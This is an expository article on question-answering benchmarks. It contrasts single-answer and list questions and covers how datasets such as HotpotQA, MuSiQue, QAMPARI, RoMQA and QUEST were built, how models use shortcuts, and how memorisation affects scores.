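# Benchmarks for questions with many answers spread over many passages, and what single-answer datasets miss

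## Questions with one answer and questions with many

Question answering is the field of computing that builds systems to answer questions in ordinary language, rather than return documents as a search engine does. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In the best-known benchmarks, each question has one short answer, such as a name or a date. In a smaller group, each question requires a complete list of items spread over many texts. The two kinds of question place different demands on a system, even when they are about the same subject.

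*Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, by Voorhees, includes a series of questions about Franz Kafka that contains both single-answer and many-answer questions. (TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, is a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, organises.) "Where was Franz Kafka born?" has one answer, so a system can stop once it finds a text that mentions his birth in Prague. "What books did he author?" has many answers, which may be spread over many texts. A theatre review might mention *The Trial*, and a translator's obituary *The Castle*. The system has to find all such texts, recognise that *The Metamorphosis* and *Die Verwandlung* are the same book, leave out books about Kafka, and decide when to stop. Unless one of the documents contains a full bibliography, nothing shows when the list is complete.

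When most of these benchmarks appeared, the usual system had a retriever, which selects passages from a large collection, and a reader, which draws answers from them. A passage is a short stretch of text that the system handles as a unit. *QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of questions with many answers, uses runs of consecutive Wikipedia sentences that average 100 words. The reader can process only a limited number of passages, K. One good passage among the K is enough to answer the question about Kafka's birthplace, but the question about the books requires every necessary passage to rank in the top K. Amouyal and colleagues point out that this is impossible when there are more than K relevant passages.

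A question's gold answer set is the list of answers that a benchmark counts as correct, and an evidence passage is a passage that supports one of those answers. The gold answer set for the birthplace question has one member, while the set for the books question contains the books that the benchmark's makers found and may be incomplete.

### Breadth and depth

A question can be hard because it has many parts, or because its parts depend on one another. Breadth is the number of separate answers or facts that a system must gather to answer in full. Depth is the number of dependent hops needed to reach an answer. A hop is a reasoning step that needs a fact from another passage and depends on an earlier step, though by convention the opening lookup counts as the first hop. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) give the example "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"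 The first hop is to find that the first president was Sam Nujoma. The second, which requires knowing his name, is to find his successor, Hifikepunye Pohamba.

Breadth and depth can vary separately, which gives four kinds of question. The two basketball examples below come from Amouyal and colleagues.

| | One answer | Many answers |
|---|---|---|
| **One hop** | Where was Franz Kafka born? | Who was drafted by the Brooklyn Nets? |
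| **Several hops** | Who succeeded the first President of Namibia? | From which country did Seattle Storm make draft selections? |

The Nets question requires one fact per player, and no player's fact depends on another's. The Storm question requires finding the players the team drafted and then a country for each. Amouyal and colleagues write r(e) for the set of everything in relation r to an entity e, so the Nets question has the form r(e) and the Storm question has the form r₂(r₁(e)). Depth is the number of nested relations. Breadth, counted in answers, is the size of the resulting set.

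A single mistake affects the score differently on a multi-hop question than on a question with many answers. Trivedi and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. They show that a model which performs every hop of a k-hop question then succeeds with probability at most pᵏ. If p is 0.9, the model gets a four-hop question right about 66% of the time, because one failed hop makes the final answer wrong. On a one-hop question with seven answers, missing one answer still leaves credit for the others. The same model finds 90% of the answers on average, though it finds all seven only about 48% of the time.

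Many questions mix the two. "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" requires two independent facts and then a comparison. MuSiQue includes a question about when the establishment that "McDonaldization" is named after first opened in the country where Horndean is located. Trivedi and colleagues break it into three steps: the name comes from McDonald's, Horndean is in England, and the first McDonald's in England opened in 1974. The first two steps are independent, so the longest chain of dependent steps is two, and counting all three overstates the question's depth.

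Researchers also use the word "multi-hop" in looser and stricter senses. In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) use it for questions that require a system to reason with information from more than one document. A request for a list of Kafka's books, gathered from a dozen articles, comes close to qualifying. In *Multi-hop Question Answering*, a survey of the field, Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2024) require multi-step reasoning, in which a system reaches intermediate conclusions and each is a necessary premise for some other conclusion. The Kafka question doesn't meet this definition, because no title is a premise for the next. The stricter sense is safer, because under the looser one almost any list question counts as multi-hop without any testing.

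### Datasets that ask for one answer

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues) takes its questions from real Google queries of eight words or more. An annotator saw each query beside one Wikipedia page from the top five search results and marked a long answer, typically a paragraph, that held all the information needed to answer. Inside it, the annotator marked a short answer of one or more entities. If the information was spread over many paragraphs, the annotator recorded no answer, just as when the page didn't contain the information at all. A list could therefore count as an answer only if a single paragraph, table or list on that page contained all of it. The dataset is large, with 307,373 training examples, but it cannot test whether a system can combine several passages, because the questions that require this are left without an answer.

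HotpotQA is designed to require two passages per question. Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers a pair of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked them to write a question that needed both. About three quarters of the pairs came from hyperlinks, where the first paragraph of one article links to another article. The linked article supplies a "bridge entity" that a system must identify first. For example, to answer "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", it must first identify Thom Yorke. The remaining pairs came from lists of similar things and produced questions comparing two of them, such as Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant. The dataset has 112,779 questions, each with a short answer.

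In about 15% of HotpotQA's development questions, the answer is the entity that meets several conditions. Yang and colleagues observe that one way to find it is to list all the entities that meet each condition, then identify the one that appears on every list. A question with one answer can therefore still require finding many entities first.

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, built a larger set, 2WikiMultihopQA, by filling templates with facts from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia. It has 192,606 questions. Most draw on two paragraphs, but those that combine a bridge with a comparison, such as which of two films has the director who was born first, draw on four. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that such questions can have several true answers in the real world, and they discarded ambiguous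 cases so that each question had only one. This removed many candidate questions about family relations and similar topics. One that remains is "Who is the grandchild of Dambar Shah?", which is worded as if the king had only one.

MuSiQue requires the deepest multi-hop reasoning of the four. Trivedi and colleagues built it by chaining together single-passage questions from five older datasets, choosing pairs in which the answer to one appears in the wording of the next. They did this because models could answer many earlier multi-hop questions through shortcuts that bypassed the intended reasoning. The dataset has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. One of the longest asks when Napoleon occupied a certain city. The question identifies the city only as the place where a woman's mother died, and the woman only as the person who introduced the Louis XVI style at court. The system must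 identify Marie Antoinette, then her mother, Maria Theresa, then Vienna, and return a single date, 1805.

### List questions and ambiguous questions

Benchmarks that ask for lists are older than any of these datasets. TREC began testing question answering in 1999 with short factual ("factoid") questions and added a list task in 2001. According to NIST's *Overview* of that year's track, the new conditions, including the list task, were meant to make the test more realistic and more difficult. Systems had to tell apart instances that they found in multiple documents. An example in NIST's *List Task* (2002) is "What are 9 novels written by John Updike?", where the number sets how many answers a system should return.

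By 2004 systems no longer had that help, and the correct response was every distinct answer in a large collection of news articles. Voorhees reports results on 55 list questions, which had between 2 and 41 answers each and 8.8 on average. The best system had an F1 score of 0.622 on them. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a system omits right answers or adds wrong ones. The same system answered 77.0% of the factoid questions correctly. By 2007 the documents included blogs as well as news. *Overview of the TREC 2007 Question Answering Track*, by Dang, Kelly and Lin, describes 85 list questions with a median of seven answers and a maximum of 64. One system again led on both kinds of question, with an F1 of 0.479 on lists and an accuracy of 70.6% on single facts. Because accuracy and F1 are different measures and were applied to different questions, the gap is only a rough sign that lists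 were harder.

It is also unclear what kind of difficulty the gap reflects. Voorhees describes a list question as "a shorthand for asking the same factoid question multiple times". On that description, a list question requires more lookups but not a longer chain of reasoning. A system that finds three of Kafka's books and misses five either did not repeat a simple lookup often enough or did not find the texts in which the lookup would have worked.

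Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) found in *AmbigQA* that many questions meant to have one answer have several. They took 14,042 questions from a version of Natural Questions that does not tie each question to a given page, and paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer. More than half of the development and test questions had at least two. For example, the first Harry Potter film could be said to have come out on 4 November 2001, when it premiered in London, or on 16 November, when it reached cinemas.

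These lists are short (Amouyal and colleagues count a median of two answers), and they arise differently from TREC's. Kafka's books all answer one reading of a question, while the two film dates answer two readings of an unclear question. Part of the difficulty is noticing that the question is unclear. Min and colleagues found that people struggle with this too. Before any checking, the lists that different workers wrote for the same questions had an agreement of only 60.8 F1 out of 100.

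### Why one answer became the norm

Single answers are easy to collect, and a program can grade them by comparing one short string with another. NIST provided answer patterns for its main task in 2001 but could not provide an equivalent for the list task, because someone had to judge each set of answers as a whole. In 2004, assessors still read every system's list in full. Questions with many answers also take more work to build. Amouyal and colleagues had crowd workers check 30,259 answers to obtain 2,000 validated questions.

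Grading by a single string also looks objective, which appealed to researchers who wanted to measure reasoning. Yang and colleagues begin their case for HotpotQA by calling question answering "a quantifiable and objective way to test the reasoning ability" of systems. But some of that objectivity comes from how researchers choose and label the questions. Ho and colleagues got one answer per question by discarding all other cases. Min and colleagues calculated that any two annotators gave matching answers only 49.2% of the time in the test set of the version of Natural Questions they used, and they attributed this largely to ambiguity.

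A benchmark that asks for many answers gives up some of that convenience, and it may test reasoning across passages, thoroughness, or both. If Voorhees's description holds for most list questions, they test thoroughness, and a high score would show that a system searches widely and stops at the right point. Amouyal and colleagues say that the reader model must also reason over a long text to produce answers that lie far apart. Questions like the one about the Seattle Storm add a second hop for every item, so they could test both abilities, but a low score does not show whether reasoning or thoroughness was at fault. Two comparisons can help separate the causes. The first adds hops while keeping the number of answers fixed. The second gives the system all the right passages. If its errors then disappear, the search caused them, and if they persist, the system had trouble reading the passages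 or combining them.

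## Do single-answer multi-hop questions need more than one passage?

A system can sometimes answer a multi-hop question in fewer hops than its writer intended. In 2019 and 2020, several researchers tested this on HotpotQA by either hiding part of the evidence from a model or preventing it from combining the parts. Models that could use only one passage at a time often answered correctly, although they should have failed if the questions needed two.

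### One paragraph or one sentence at a time

In HotpotQA's standard test, each question comes with two "gold" paragraphs, which the question's writer worked from, and eight distractors, which a program chose because they share words with the question. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to read the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, the model produced a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The final answer came from the paragraph with the lowest score. The model could not use one paragraph when reading another, so it could not carry a result from one hop to the next.

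This model scored 67.08 F1. For a short answer, F1 measures how much the words of the system's answer overlap with those of the gold answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. The best system in the comparison, which could combine paragraphs, scored 69.76 on a different part of the dataset.

One of their examples asks for the former name of an animal, which it identifies only as the one whose habitat a certain reserve, the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, exists to protect. The intended route starts at the paragraph on the Lomako reserve, which says that it protects the bonobo, and goes on to the paragraph on the bonobo, which gives the answer, "pygmy chimpanzee". The shortcut goes like this:

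1. Ignore the reserve and keep only "former name of the animal".
2. Look for a paragraph about an animal. Nine of the ten are about places: nature reserves, a national park, a French commune, two small islands. One mentions goats, but only as the inhabitants of an island.
3. Read the one paragraph left. It describes the bonobo as "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee".
4. Return that name.

The Lomako paragraph plays no part. The distractors are to blame here. Most of them contain the French words for "nature reserve", which is presumably why the program chose them, and none describes another animal with a former name. (The bonobo paragraph also gives "dwarf or gracile chimpanzee" as rarer former names, so the question arguably has more than one answer anyway.)

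People can use such shortcuts too. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 of the bridge questions, in which one paragraph leads to the other. Students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.37 F1. Other students, who did not see the gold paragraph that lacked the answer, still scored 82.06.

The researchers sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 were like the bonobo question and might need two hops if the distractors were better. In 26, the question contained more detail than it needed. One asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures, but the company had only one founder, so even better distractors would not make the second paragraph necessary. Eight did not involve two steps, and four had faulty answers. Questions that compare two numbers or dates were harder for the one-paragraph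 model, which did little better than chance on them.

Stronger distractors hindered a model that reads each paragraph alone, but less so once it was trained on them. When Min and colleagues chose distractors that their model was likely to take wrong answers from, its score fell to 46.84, but retraining on similar paragraphs raised it to 60.10. Searching all of Wikipedia lowered the score to 38.40, largely because the search often missed the gold paragraphs. With 500 retrieved paragraphs the model scored 39.12, and adding the gold ones raised this to 53.12. A low score on a large collection is therefore weak evidence that the questions need several hops.

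Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, applied the same idea to single sentences. Their model scored each sentence against the question separately, and the top-scoring sentence contained the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, against 5.4% for a random choice. For example, one question asks in what city the hotel company of the Oberoi family has its head office. The sentence that places the Oberoi Group's head office in Delhi also contains the words "hotel company" and "head office", so matching words is enough to find it. The 57.2% is a generous estimate, because choosing a sentence is easier than extracting the answer from it. The same model reached 88.0% on SQuAD, where few questions need more than one hop, so HotpotQA's design did make single-sentence reading less effective.

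Chen and Durrett also tested a model without any documents on WikiHop, another multi-hop dataset, where a system picks its answer from a list of candidates. The model saw only the question and the candidates and was right 59.7% of the time, while three published systems that read the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. A model can answer without the documents when, for example, the question asks for someone's employer and only one candidate is an organisation.

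### Did ordinary models take the shortcuts?

These experiments showed that a model could score well without connecting passages, but not that models built to connect passages were failing to do so. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test for this failure. The paper uses the term "disconnected reasoning" for when a model draws on separate parts of the evidence without letting one guide its use of another. Its example is a question about a country that became independent when the cold war started. A model should find the year, 1947, and use it to select India. But if only one paragraph mentions a country gaining independence, the model can select India without knowing the year.

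For a question with two supporting facts, the test runs the model twice, deleting a different fact each time, and keeps the answer with the higher confidence. If that answer is right, the model did not need to combine the two facts. With more facts, the test covers every way of dividing them into two groups (three ways for three facts, seven for four), and success on any one division counts as disconnected reasoning.

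XLNet, then a recent large language model, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. By this test, only 17.5 of those points came from connecting facts, about as many as for a much simpler, older network. On a measure that combined answers with the choice of supporting paragraphs, XLNet led the older network by 14 points, and 3 of those came from connecting facts. Most of the apparent progress on HotpotQA therefore came from something other than better connecting of facts.

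As a check, Trivedi and colleagues restricted a version of XLNet to one paragraph at a time. Its score barely changed when they deleted facts, as it should for a model that cannot connect them. They also acknowledge that a model that already knows when the cold war began can properly connect that year to India's independence, and the test will still count its reasoning as disconnected. This weakness matters more for models that know more.

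### How MuSiQue blocks shortcuts

The same group built MuSiQue to prevent shortcuts when writing the questions. They start from a model that gets each hop right with probability p, and so gets all k hops right with probability at most pᵏ. Let r be the probability of answering the last step without the previous step's result. A model that skips straight to the last step succeeds with probability up to r, however many hops the question has. If p is 0.9 and r is 0.7, performing every hop is better on a two-hop question (0.81 against 0.7), but skipping is better on a four-hop question (0.7 against 0.66). Adding hops therefore makes shortcuts more attractive unless r is very low.

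To keep r low, Trivedi and colleagues filtered the pairs of single-passage questions they meant to join. They removed an opening question if trained models could answer it without any paragraph. For a closing question, they deleted the name that the opening question would supply, so "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" would become "Who succeeded…?" They gave models this truncated question with the right paragraph and nine distractors, and rejected the closing question if the models could still find the answer. Only 26.5% of closing questions passed, compared with 74.5% of opening ones.

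The researchers then chained the surviving pairs and made sure no training question shared a step, intermediate answer or supporting paragraph with a test question. Each question came with 20 paragraphs, including distractors taken from the evidence for other questions. They found these distractors by searching with the question's steps, minus the linking names, so a distractor was likely to contain something of the right type. Finally, crowd workers rewrote each chain as one question.

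To compare datasets, Trivedi and colleagues trained models on about 20,000 questions from each. The table gives F1 scores for answers.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Best multi-hop model | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| Model reading one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model reading only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Model reading only the paragraphs | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |

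The one-paragraph model scored about half as much on MuSiQue as on the other two datasets. Its result on 2WikiMultihopQA and the 50.1 scored by a model that never saw the question are both hard to reconcile with the claim by Ho and colleagues that their dataset "ensures multi-hop reasoning".

MuSiQue tests the steps of its construction by removing them one at a time. Without the filter on pairs, the one-paragraph model's score rose from 32.0 to 59.2. With an ordinary random split into training and test questions, it rose to 85.1, so memorising steps from the training questions was an even bigger shortcut than guessing by type.

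MuSiQue reduced shortcuts without eliminating them. A model that Trivedi and colleagues trained for disconnected reasoning scored 37.8 on it, compared with 47.3 for a model of the same design trained normally. Their best step-by-step model scored 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop, the kind of decline that pᵏ predicts. A model that read everything at once scored near 42 on two-, three- and four-hop questions alike, which is hard to explain if it was performing every hop.

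A stricter version of the dataset pairs each question with a copy that lacks the evidence for one step, and gives credit only if the model correctly identifies which copy is answerable. On this version, the one-paragraph model's test score fell from 35.7 to 2.3, and the best model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

### Models that already know the answers

Current language models were trained on Wikipedia, the source of all these datasets, so deleting a paragraph from the input doesn't remove what the model learned from it in training. *REALHOP* (2026) lists three ways a model can still answer correctly after a hop's evidence is removed: it recalls the answer, finds the same fact in another passage, or infers the answer from surface cues. The experiments of 2019 and 2020 mainly examined surface cues, but recall is now at least as important.

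In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the questions without the paragraphs. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched the gold answer exactly on 41% of HotpotQA questions, 35% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 27% of MuSiQue questions. With the paragraphs, it scored 69% on HotpotQA, so memory alone could account for more than half of its score. Without the paragraphs, the other eight models scored 26% to 39% on HotpotQA and 7% to 17% on MuSiQue.

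Jenkins, Vinayak and Hu (2026), in *GRASP*, found much the same with Gemini 3 Flash, a newer Google model, run with minimal thinking. The table gives the model's F1 scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Gemini 3 Flash | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 53.2 | 49.0 | 29.1 |
| With one round of search | 70.2 | 42.0 | 46.6 |
| With the best multi-step search system | 80.7 | 82.5 | 65.1 |

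On 2WikiMultihopQA, the model did worse with a single search than with no search. This is probably because each question names only the start of the chain of facts, so the search returned passages about the wrong thing and the model based its answers on them. The gain of about 40 points from searching in several steps is reasonable evidence that many of these questions need more than one passage when a system has to find the evidence itself.

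Some tests find that models answer far fewer questions from memory. *ROZA Graphs* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered none of 50 MuSiQue questions without passages, but got 70% to 73% right with them. Gemini 3 Flash matched 17.8% of MuSiQue answers exactly from memory. A model with that success rate would get all 50 wrong less than once in ten thousand tries, so chance does not explain the difference. GPT-5-mini may know less, or it may decline to guess when it is unsure. Training can also change how much a model retrieves from memory. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning raised one model's exact matches on HotpotQA from 7.5% to 17.0%. In many of the newly correct cases, the model gave the answer earlier in its reasoning rather than working through more steps. A model's score without passages is therefore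 better read as a minimum for what it knows.

It is also unclear how models answer correctly without the paragraphs. Fang and colleagues treat such answers as a sign of leakage, meaning that the test questions were in the training data. But a model could also have learned the separate facts and combined them, which would be multi-hop reasoning without reading. In a more telling test, they reworded HotpotQA questions to contradict the originals, so that the old answers should no longer be right. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the old answer to 40% of them, and GPT-4o to 18%. This suggests that the models associate the topic with the answer and make little use of the question's exact meaning. Rewording questions without changing their meaning gave mixed results. GPT-4o's score fell from 69% to 57% on HotpotQA, but several models improved on one dataset or the other.

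*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models carry out multi-step reasoning, describes a similar pattern inside the models. Some directly link the first and last entities of a chain and skip the one in the middle. In one study it covers, performance fell to nearly a third once the researchers excluded such links.

### What the datasets can still measure

Jenkins and colleagues call HotpotQA "near-solved" and attribute this to both the dataset's shortcuts and the models' memory. The best search system in their tests scored 80.7, close to the 84.5 that people scored in the MuSiQue comparison, though on different questions and in a different setting. Noise in the answers may explain much of the remaining gap. HotpotQA is therefore of little use now for testing whether a new model can connect passages.

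MuSiQue leaves more room for improvement, especially on four-hop questions. *SupportChain* (2026), which tests small models, reports that none of the chains a system attempted was right for 27.7% of MuSiQue questions, and for 52.4% of those with four hops. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026), the retrieved passages were enough to answer 68.5% of first hops but only 18.5% of fourth hops, mainly because the search missed the right passage. These are not the strongest models now available, so the scores are better evidence of where the difficulty lies than of how well the best models would do.

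How many of the remaining errors are reasoning errors depends on the system. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) classifies 100 wrong MuSiQue answers from a small model that used a simple keyword search. Irrelevant search results caused 48 of them, and faulty multi-hop reasoning caused 12. *PRISM* (2025), with a stronger search, reports that about 53% of wrong MuSiQue answers came after the system had found all the evidence. Jenkins and colleagues inspected 50 wrong answers from their own system and attributed 36 to reasoning, 8 to search and 6 to the dataset. Of the 36 reasoning errors, 23 were misjudgements within a single step, such as choosing the most prominent candidate in a passage, and 13 came from breaking the question up wrongly. So even when a system searches well, its wrong answers on MuSiQue often come from misreading a single passage.

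Newer datasets try to exclude questions that models can answer from memory, or to show which reasoning step failed. *RECON* (2026) put 1,604 questions to three models without any documents and dropped those that at least two answered correctly. Its evaluation set has 1,414 questions. *Omanic* (2026) introduces 967 four-hop questions with an answer for every step, so that researchers can see where a chain broke. Every MuSiQue question also comes with its sub-questions and intermediate answers, as *ConRAG* (2026) notes, though researchers usually score only the final answer. *Omanic*'s criticism that datasets such as MuSiQue lack step-by-step answers is therefore not quite fair.

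### Whether many answers would fix the problem

The bonobo shortcut works because only one paragraph contains an answer of the right type. Questions with many answers seem to remedy this problem. If a question has seven answers, finding one by luck gives only a seventh of the list, and returning everything of the right type adds wrong answers as well as right ones.

But a shortcut that works on one item can work on all of them. Suppose that each of the seven answers is two hops away. With p at 0.9, a model that performs both hops finds any given answer 81% of the time. If a shortcut finds any given answer 60% of the time, it recovers 60% of the list on average, which matches its success rate on single-answer questions. A longer list reduces the role of luck but doesn't change the shortcut's average score. The chance of finding the complete list is about 3% for the shortcut (0.6⁷) and 23%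 for the model that performs both hops (0.81⁷), so a score that accepts only complete lists would separate the two much better than one that gives partial credit. This assumes that the shortcut succeeds or fails on each item independently. If one web page lists all seven answers, a single lookup finds them together.

The basketball questions show both problems. The Brooklyn Nets question has only one hop, however many answers it has. The Seattle Storm question, which asks for countries, nominally has two, but a single passage may well supply both facts, because a player's biography may open with her nationality and name the team that drafted her a sentence later. A model could also guess that the United States is one of the answers without reading anything.

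The shortcut experiments described here all used questions with one answer, but their designs would also work for questions with many answers. For each country in the Storm question's gold answer set, a researcher could delete every passage that links a player from that country to the team, keep the passages that give the players' nationalities, and check whether the model still returns the country. The choice of distractors would matter as much as it did for the bonobo. If every player in the supplied passages was a Storm draft pick, a model could list every country it saw and be right. The passages would therefore have to include players drafted by other teams who came from countries outside the answer set.

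## How multi-answer datasets are built

A multi-answer benchmark needs a full list of answers to each question and text that supports every answer. Some researchers start from a database that already contains the lists and use a program to turn them into questions. This produces many thousands of questions, but only about things the database records. Others have people write the questions first and then work out the answers by hand. These questions are closer to what someone might want to know, but there are fewer of them because people have to spend time on every answer.

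### From Wikidata to a question

QAMPARI's main source is Wikidata, which stores facts as triples of an entity, a relation and another entity, such as (Barack Obama, received award, Nobel Peace Prize). A simple query r(e), such as the Brooklyn Nets question, collects every entity x that completes the triple:

r(e) = {x : (x, r, e) is in Wikidata}

If r is "received award" and e is the Nobel Peace Prize, the result is the list of the prize's winners. Amouyal and colleagues turned such lists into questions in six steps.

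1. They picked 135 relations by hand, choosing common ones that produce long lists, and wrote a question template for each, such as "Who received the award X?" Some relations were too vague. "What is located in Paris?" could mean buildings, districts or companies, so they split that relation by type of answer, which gave questions like "Which cultural organization is located in Paris?"
2. A program combined these relations with every entity in Wikidata and kept the queries that had at least five answers. There were 1,431,268 of them.
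3. The program then looked for evidence. For each answer, it searched the Wikipedia page of one entity for sentences that mention the other. A mention is not always evidence, though. The page on the film *The Goonies* names Steven Spielberg several times, but mostly not as a screenwriter. An entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, therefore read each sentence along with the two before it. It checked whether they supported a statement such as "The Goonies has Steven Spielberg as screenwriter". In a manual check, this step removed 70% of the false matches and 7.5% of the correct ones.
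4. The researchers kept a query only if at least 80% of its answers had evidence and the number of supported answers was between 5 and 200. This left 60,792 simple queries, about 4% of the original number.
5. For the 2,000 development and test questions, crowd workers checked each answer against the linked Wikipedia text, ignoring tables and infoboxes. To catch careless workers, the researchers planted wrong answers in 10% of the cases. The workers confirmed 96.6% of the real answers.
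6. Workers reworded all the development and test questions, and 3,000 of the training questions, into ordinary English. The other training questions, nearly 59,000, keep their template wording.

The 80% rule prevents one obscure answer without evidence from disqualifying a long list. But the gold answer set omits any answer without evidence, even if it is true, so a query with ten answers in Wikidata can become a question with eight.

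The evidence search keeps an answer only if a sentence on one entity's page names the other entity and the entailment model accepts the short passage around it as proof. This is also likely to exclude facts that a reader would have to piece together from several paragraphs. As a result, although the finished questions need many passages, each passage tends to state its fact plainly.

As a precaution against memorised patterns, Amouyal and colleagues randomly split the 135 relations into two halves, one for training and one for testing. A model that learns in training how Wikipedia usually words "received award" gets no direct help from this on test questions, because they use other relations.

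### Combining two relations

Half of the development and test questions combine two conditions or relations. An intersection query keeps the entities that belong to two lists at once:

r₁(e₁) ∩ r₂(e₂) = {x : (x, r₁, e₁) and (x, r₂, e₂) are both in Wikidata}

The question "What movies were produced and directed by Clint Eastwood?" combines a list of films he produced with a list of films he directed. *Unforgiven* is an answer because it is on both lists, while *Play Misty for Me* is excluded because he directed it but Robert Daley produced it. The program required the two lists to share at least five answers and rejected pairs in which one list contained all of the other. The second rule prevented questions like "Which competition was won by Manchester City and had Manchester City as a participant?", where the second condition adds nothing because a club can't win a competition it did not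 enter.

A composition query applies one relation to the results of another:

r₂(r₁(e)) = {x : for some y, (x, r₂, y) and (y, r₁, e) are both in Wikidata}

In "From which country did Seattle Storm make draft selections?", e is the team, y is any player it drafted, and x is that player's country. Lauren Jackson adds Australia to the answers, while Sue Bird and Breanna Stewart both add the United States, which counts once. The words "for some y" make the question easier than it looks, because a system needs to find only one player from each country. It can miss most of the team's draft picks and still return a perfect list.

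For compositions, Amouyal and colleagues chose another 423 relations by hand and required evidence for both links. Intersections needed no new evidence, because the program had already found support for each condition separately.

To cover topics that Wikidata's relations do not, the researchers also used 1,897 Wikipedia tables with titles of the form "List of X". The title becomes a simple question, such as one asking for all nuclear whistleblowers. The researchers call a question a composition if it also specifies a value in another column, as in "What are the museums found in Concord, Massachusetts?" But the added value acts as a filter, because a system has to find things that are museums and are in Concord, and it can check the two conditions in either order.

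Of the 2,000 development and test questions in QAMPARI, 1,000 are simple, 400 are Wikidata intersections, 200 are table questions with a filter, and 400 are Wikidata compositions. Only the compositions, one in five questions, have a second hop that depends on the first. Questions with more depth tend to have fewer answers. Simple Wikidata questions average 15.7 answers, intersections 8.9, and compositions 8.8.

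### Negation and groups of related questions

Zhong, Shi and colleagues (2022) also started from Wikidata to build *RoMQA*, but they generated questions in groups. To test whether a system that answers one question correctly can also answer closely related ones, they report the worst score in each group as well as the average.

Each group starts from a cluster of conditions that have at least two answers in common. "Is a pianist" and "was born in Paris" belong together because Gilbert Amy and Claude Helffer meet both. If P is the set of pianists, B the set of people born in Paris and W the set of Western classical musicians, one cluster leads to three questions:

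- P ∩ B ∩ W: "Which pianists born in Paris play Western classical music?"
- P ∩ B: "Who was a pianist born in Paris?"
- (P ∩ W) ∖ B: "Who was a Western classical music pianist, not born in Paris?"

The symbol ∖ means "but not". Anne Queffélec, a classical pianist born in Paris, is an answer to the first two questions. André Watts, who was born in Nuremberg, is an answer only to the third.

A program generated the variants by copying the cluster up to five times. In each copy, it dropped each condition with probability 0.1, negated it with probability 0.1, and kept at most four conditions. Zhong and colleagues used negation sparingly because early trials with more of it produced unnatural questions. They also removed redundant conditions, such as being born in the United States for American presidents, and discarded any query with 5,000 answers or more. A crowd worker then wrote each question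 from the list of conditions, and two others checked that it matched. The researchers dropped the 11% of questions on which the workers disagreed.

Negation makes gaps in the database more harmful because a missing fact can add false answers as well as leave out correct ones. Suppose a pianist was born in Paris, but Wikidata doesn't record her birthplace. She will be missing from the answers to the second question, and a system that names her will unfairly lose credit. Because the third question is negated, its answers will wrongly include her.

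Evidence for a negated condition is also unusual. No article is likely to say that Watts was not born in Paris, so a reader has to infer it from the fact that he was born in Nuremberg. RoMQA requires this small inference for every candidate, and the list of candidates may be very long.

### Set operations over Wikipedia categories

Wikipedia's editors sort articles into categories such as "1991 novels" and "Novels set in Iceland". Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues (2023), in *QUEST*, used these as ready-made lists. They chose four subjects (films, books, plants and animals) and combined up to three categories with seven templates:

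| Template | Example |
|---|---|
| A | 2004 German novels |
| A ∪ B | Trees of Manitoba or Subarctic America |
| A ∩ B | 1991 novels set in Iceland |
| A ∖ B | Indian sport films that are not about cricket |
| A ∪ B ∪ C | Novels set in Nanjing, Hebei, or Jiangsu |
| A ∩ B ∩ C | 2020s drama films shot in Cleveland |
| A ∩ B ∖ C | Orchids of Indonesia and Malaysia but not Thailand |

The researchers chose the categories so that each operation would matter. For A ∩ B, each category had to contain more than 50 entities, but the overlap had to contain only 2 to 20, so a system that ignores one condition will return far too many answers. For A ∪ B, the categories had to overlap, but by less than a third of their combined size, which kept them related without making either redundant.

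One crowd worker reworded each query, and three others judged whether the new version was fluent, kept the meaning and sounded like something a real user might type. This removed about 11% of the queries, and the finished dataset has 3,357. For films and books, workers also read the article on each answer and marked the sentences that supported it. They rejected 23.7% of the answers taken from the categories, because the articles did not support them.

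The researchers did not collect these judgements for plants and animals because making them required too much specialist knowledge. Questions on those subjects average more than 12 answers, compared with fewer than 9 for films and books. Part of the difference may arise because nobody removed unsupported answers from the plant and animal questions. Workers often disagreed even about films. In a pilot study, three workers agreed on whether an article was relevant in only 61.4% of cases.

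QUEST's questions have many answers, but Malaviya and colleagues deliberately do not focus on multi-hop reasoning. They state that a system can judge each answer from that entity's own article. Learning about one answer does not help the system find another. A question's conditions can still be hard to check, because the evidence may be in different parts of the article, and about 30% of the answers have only partial evidence.

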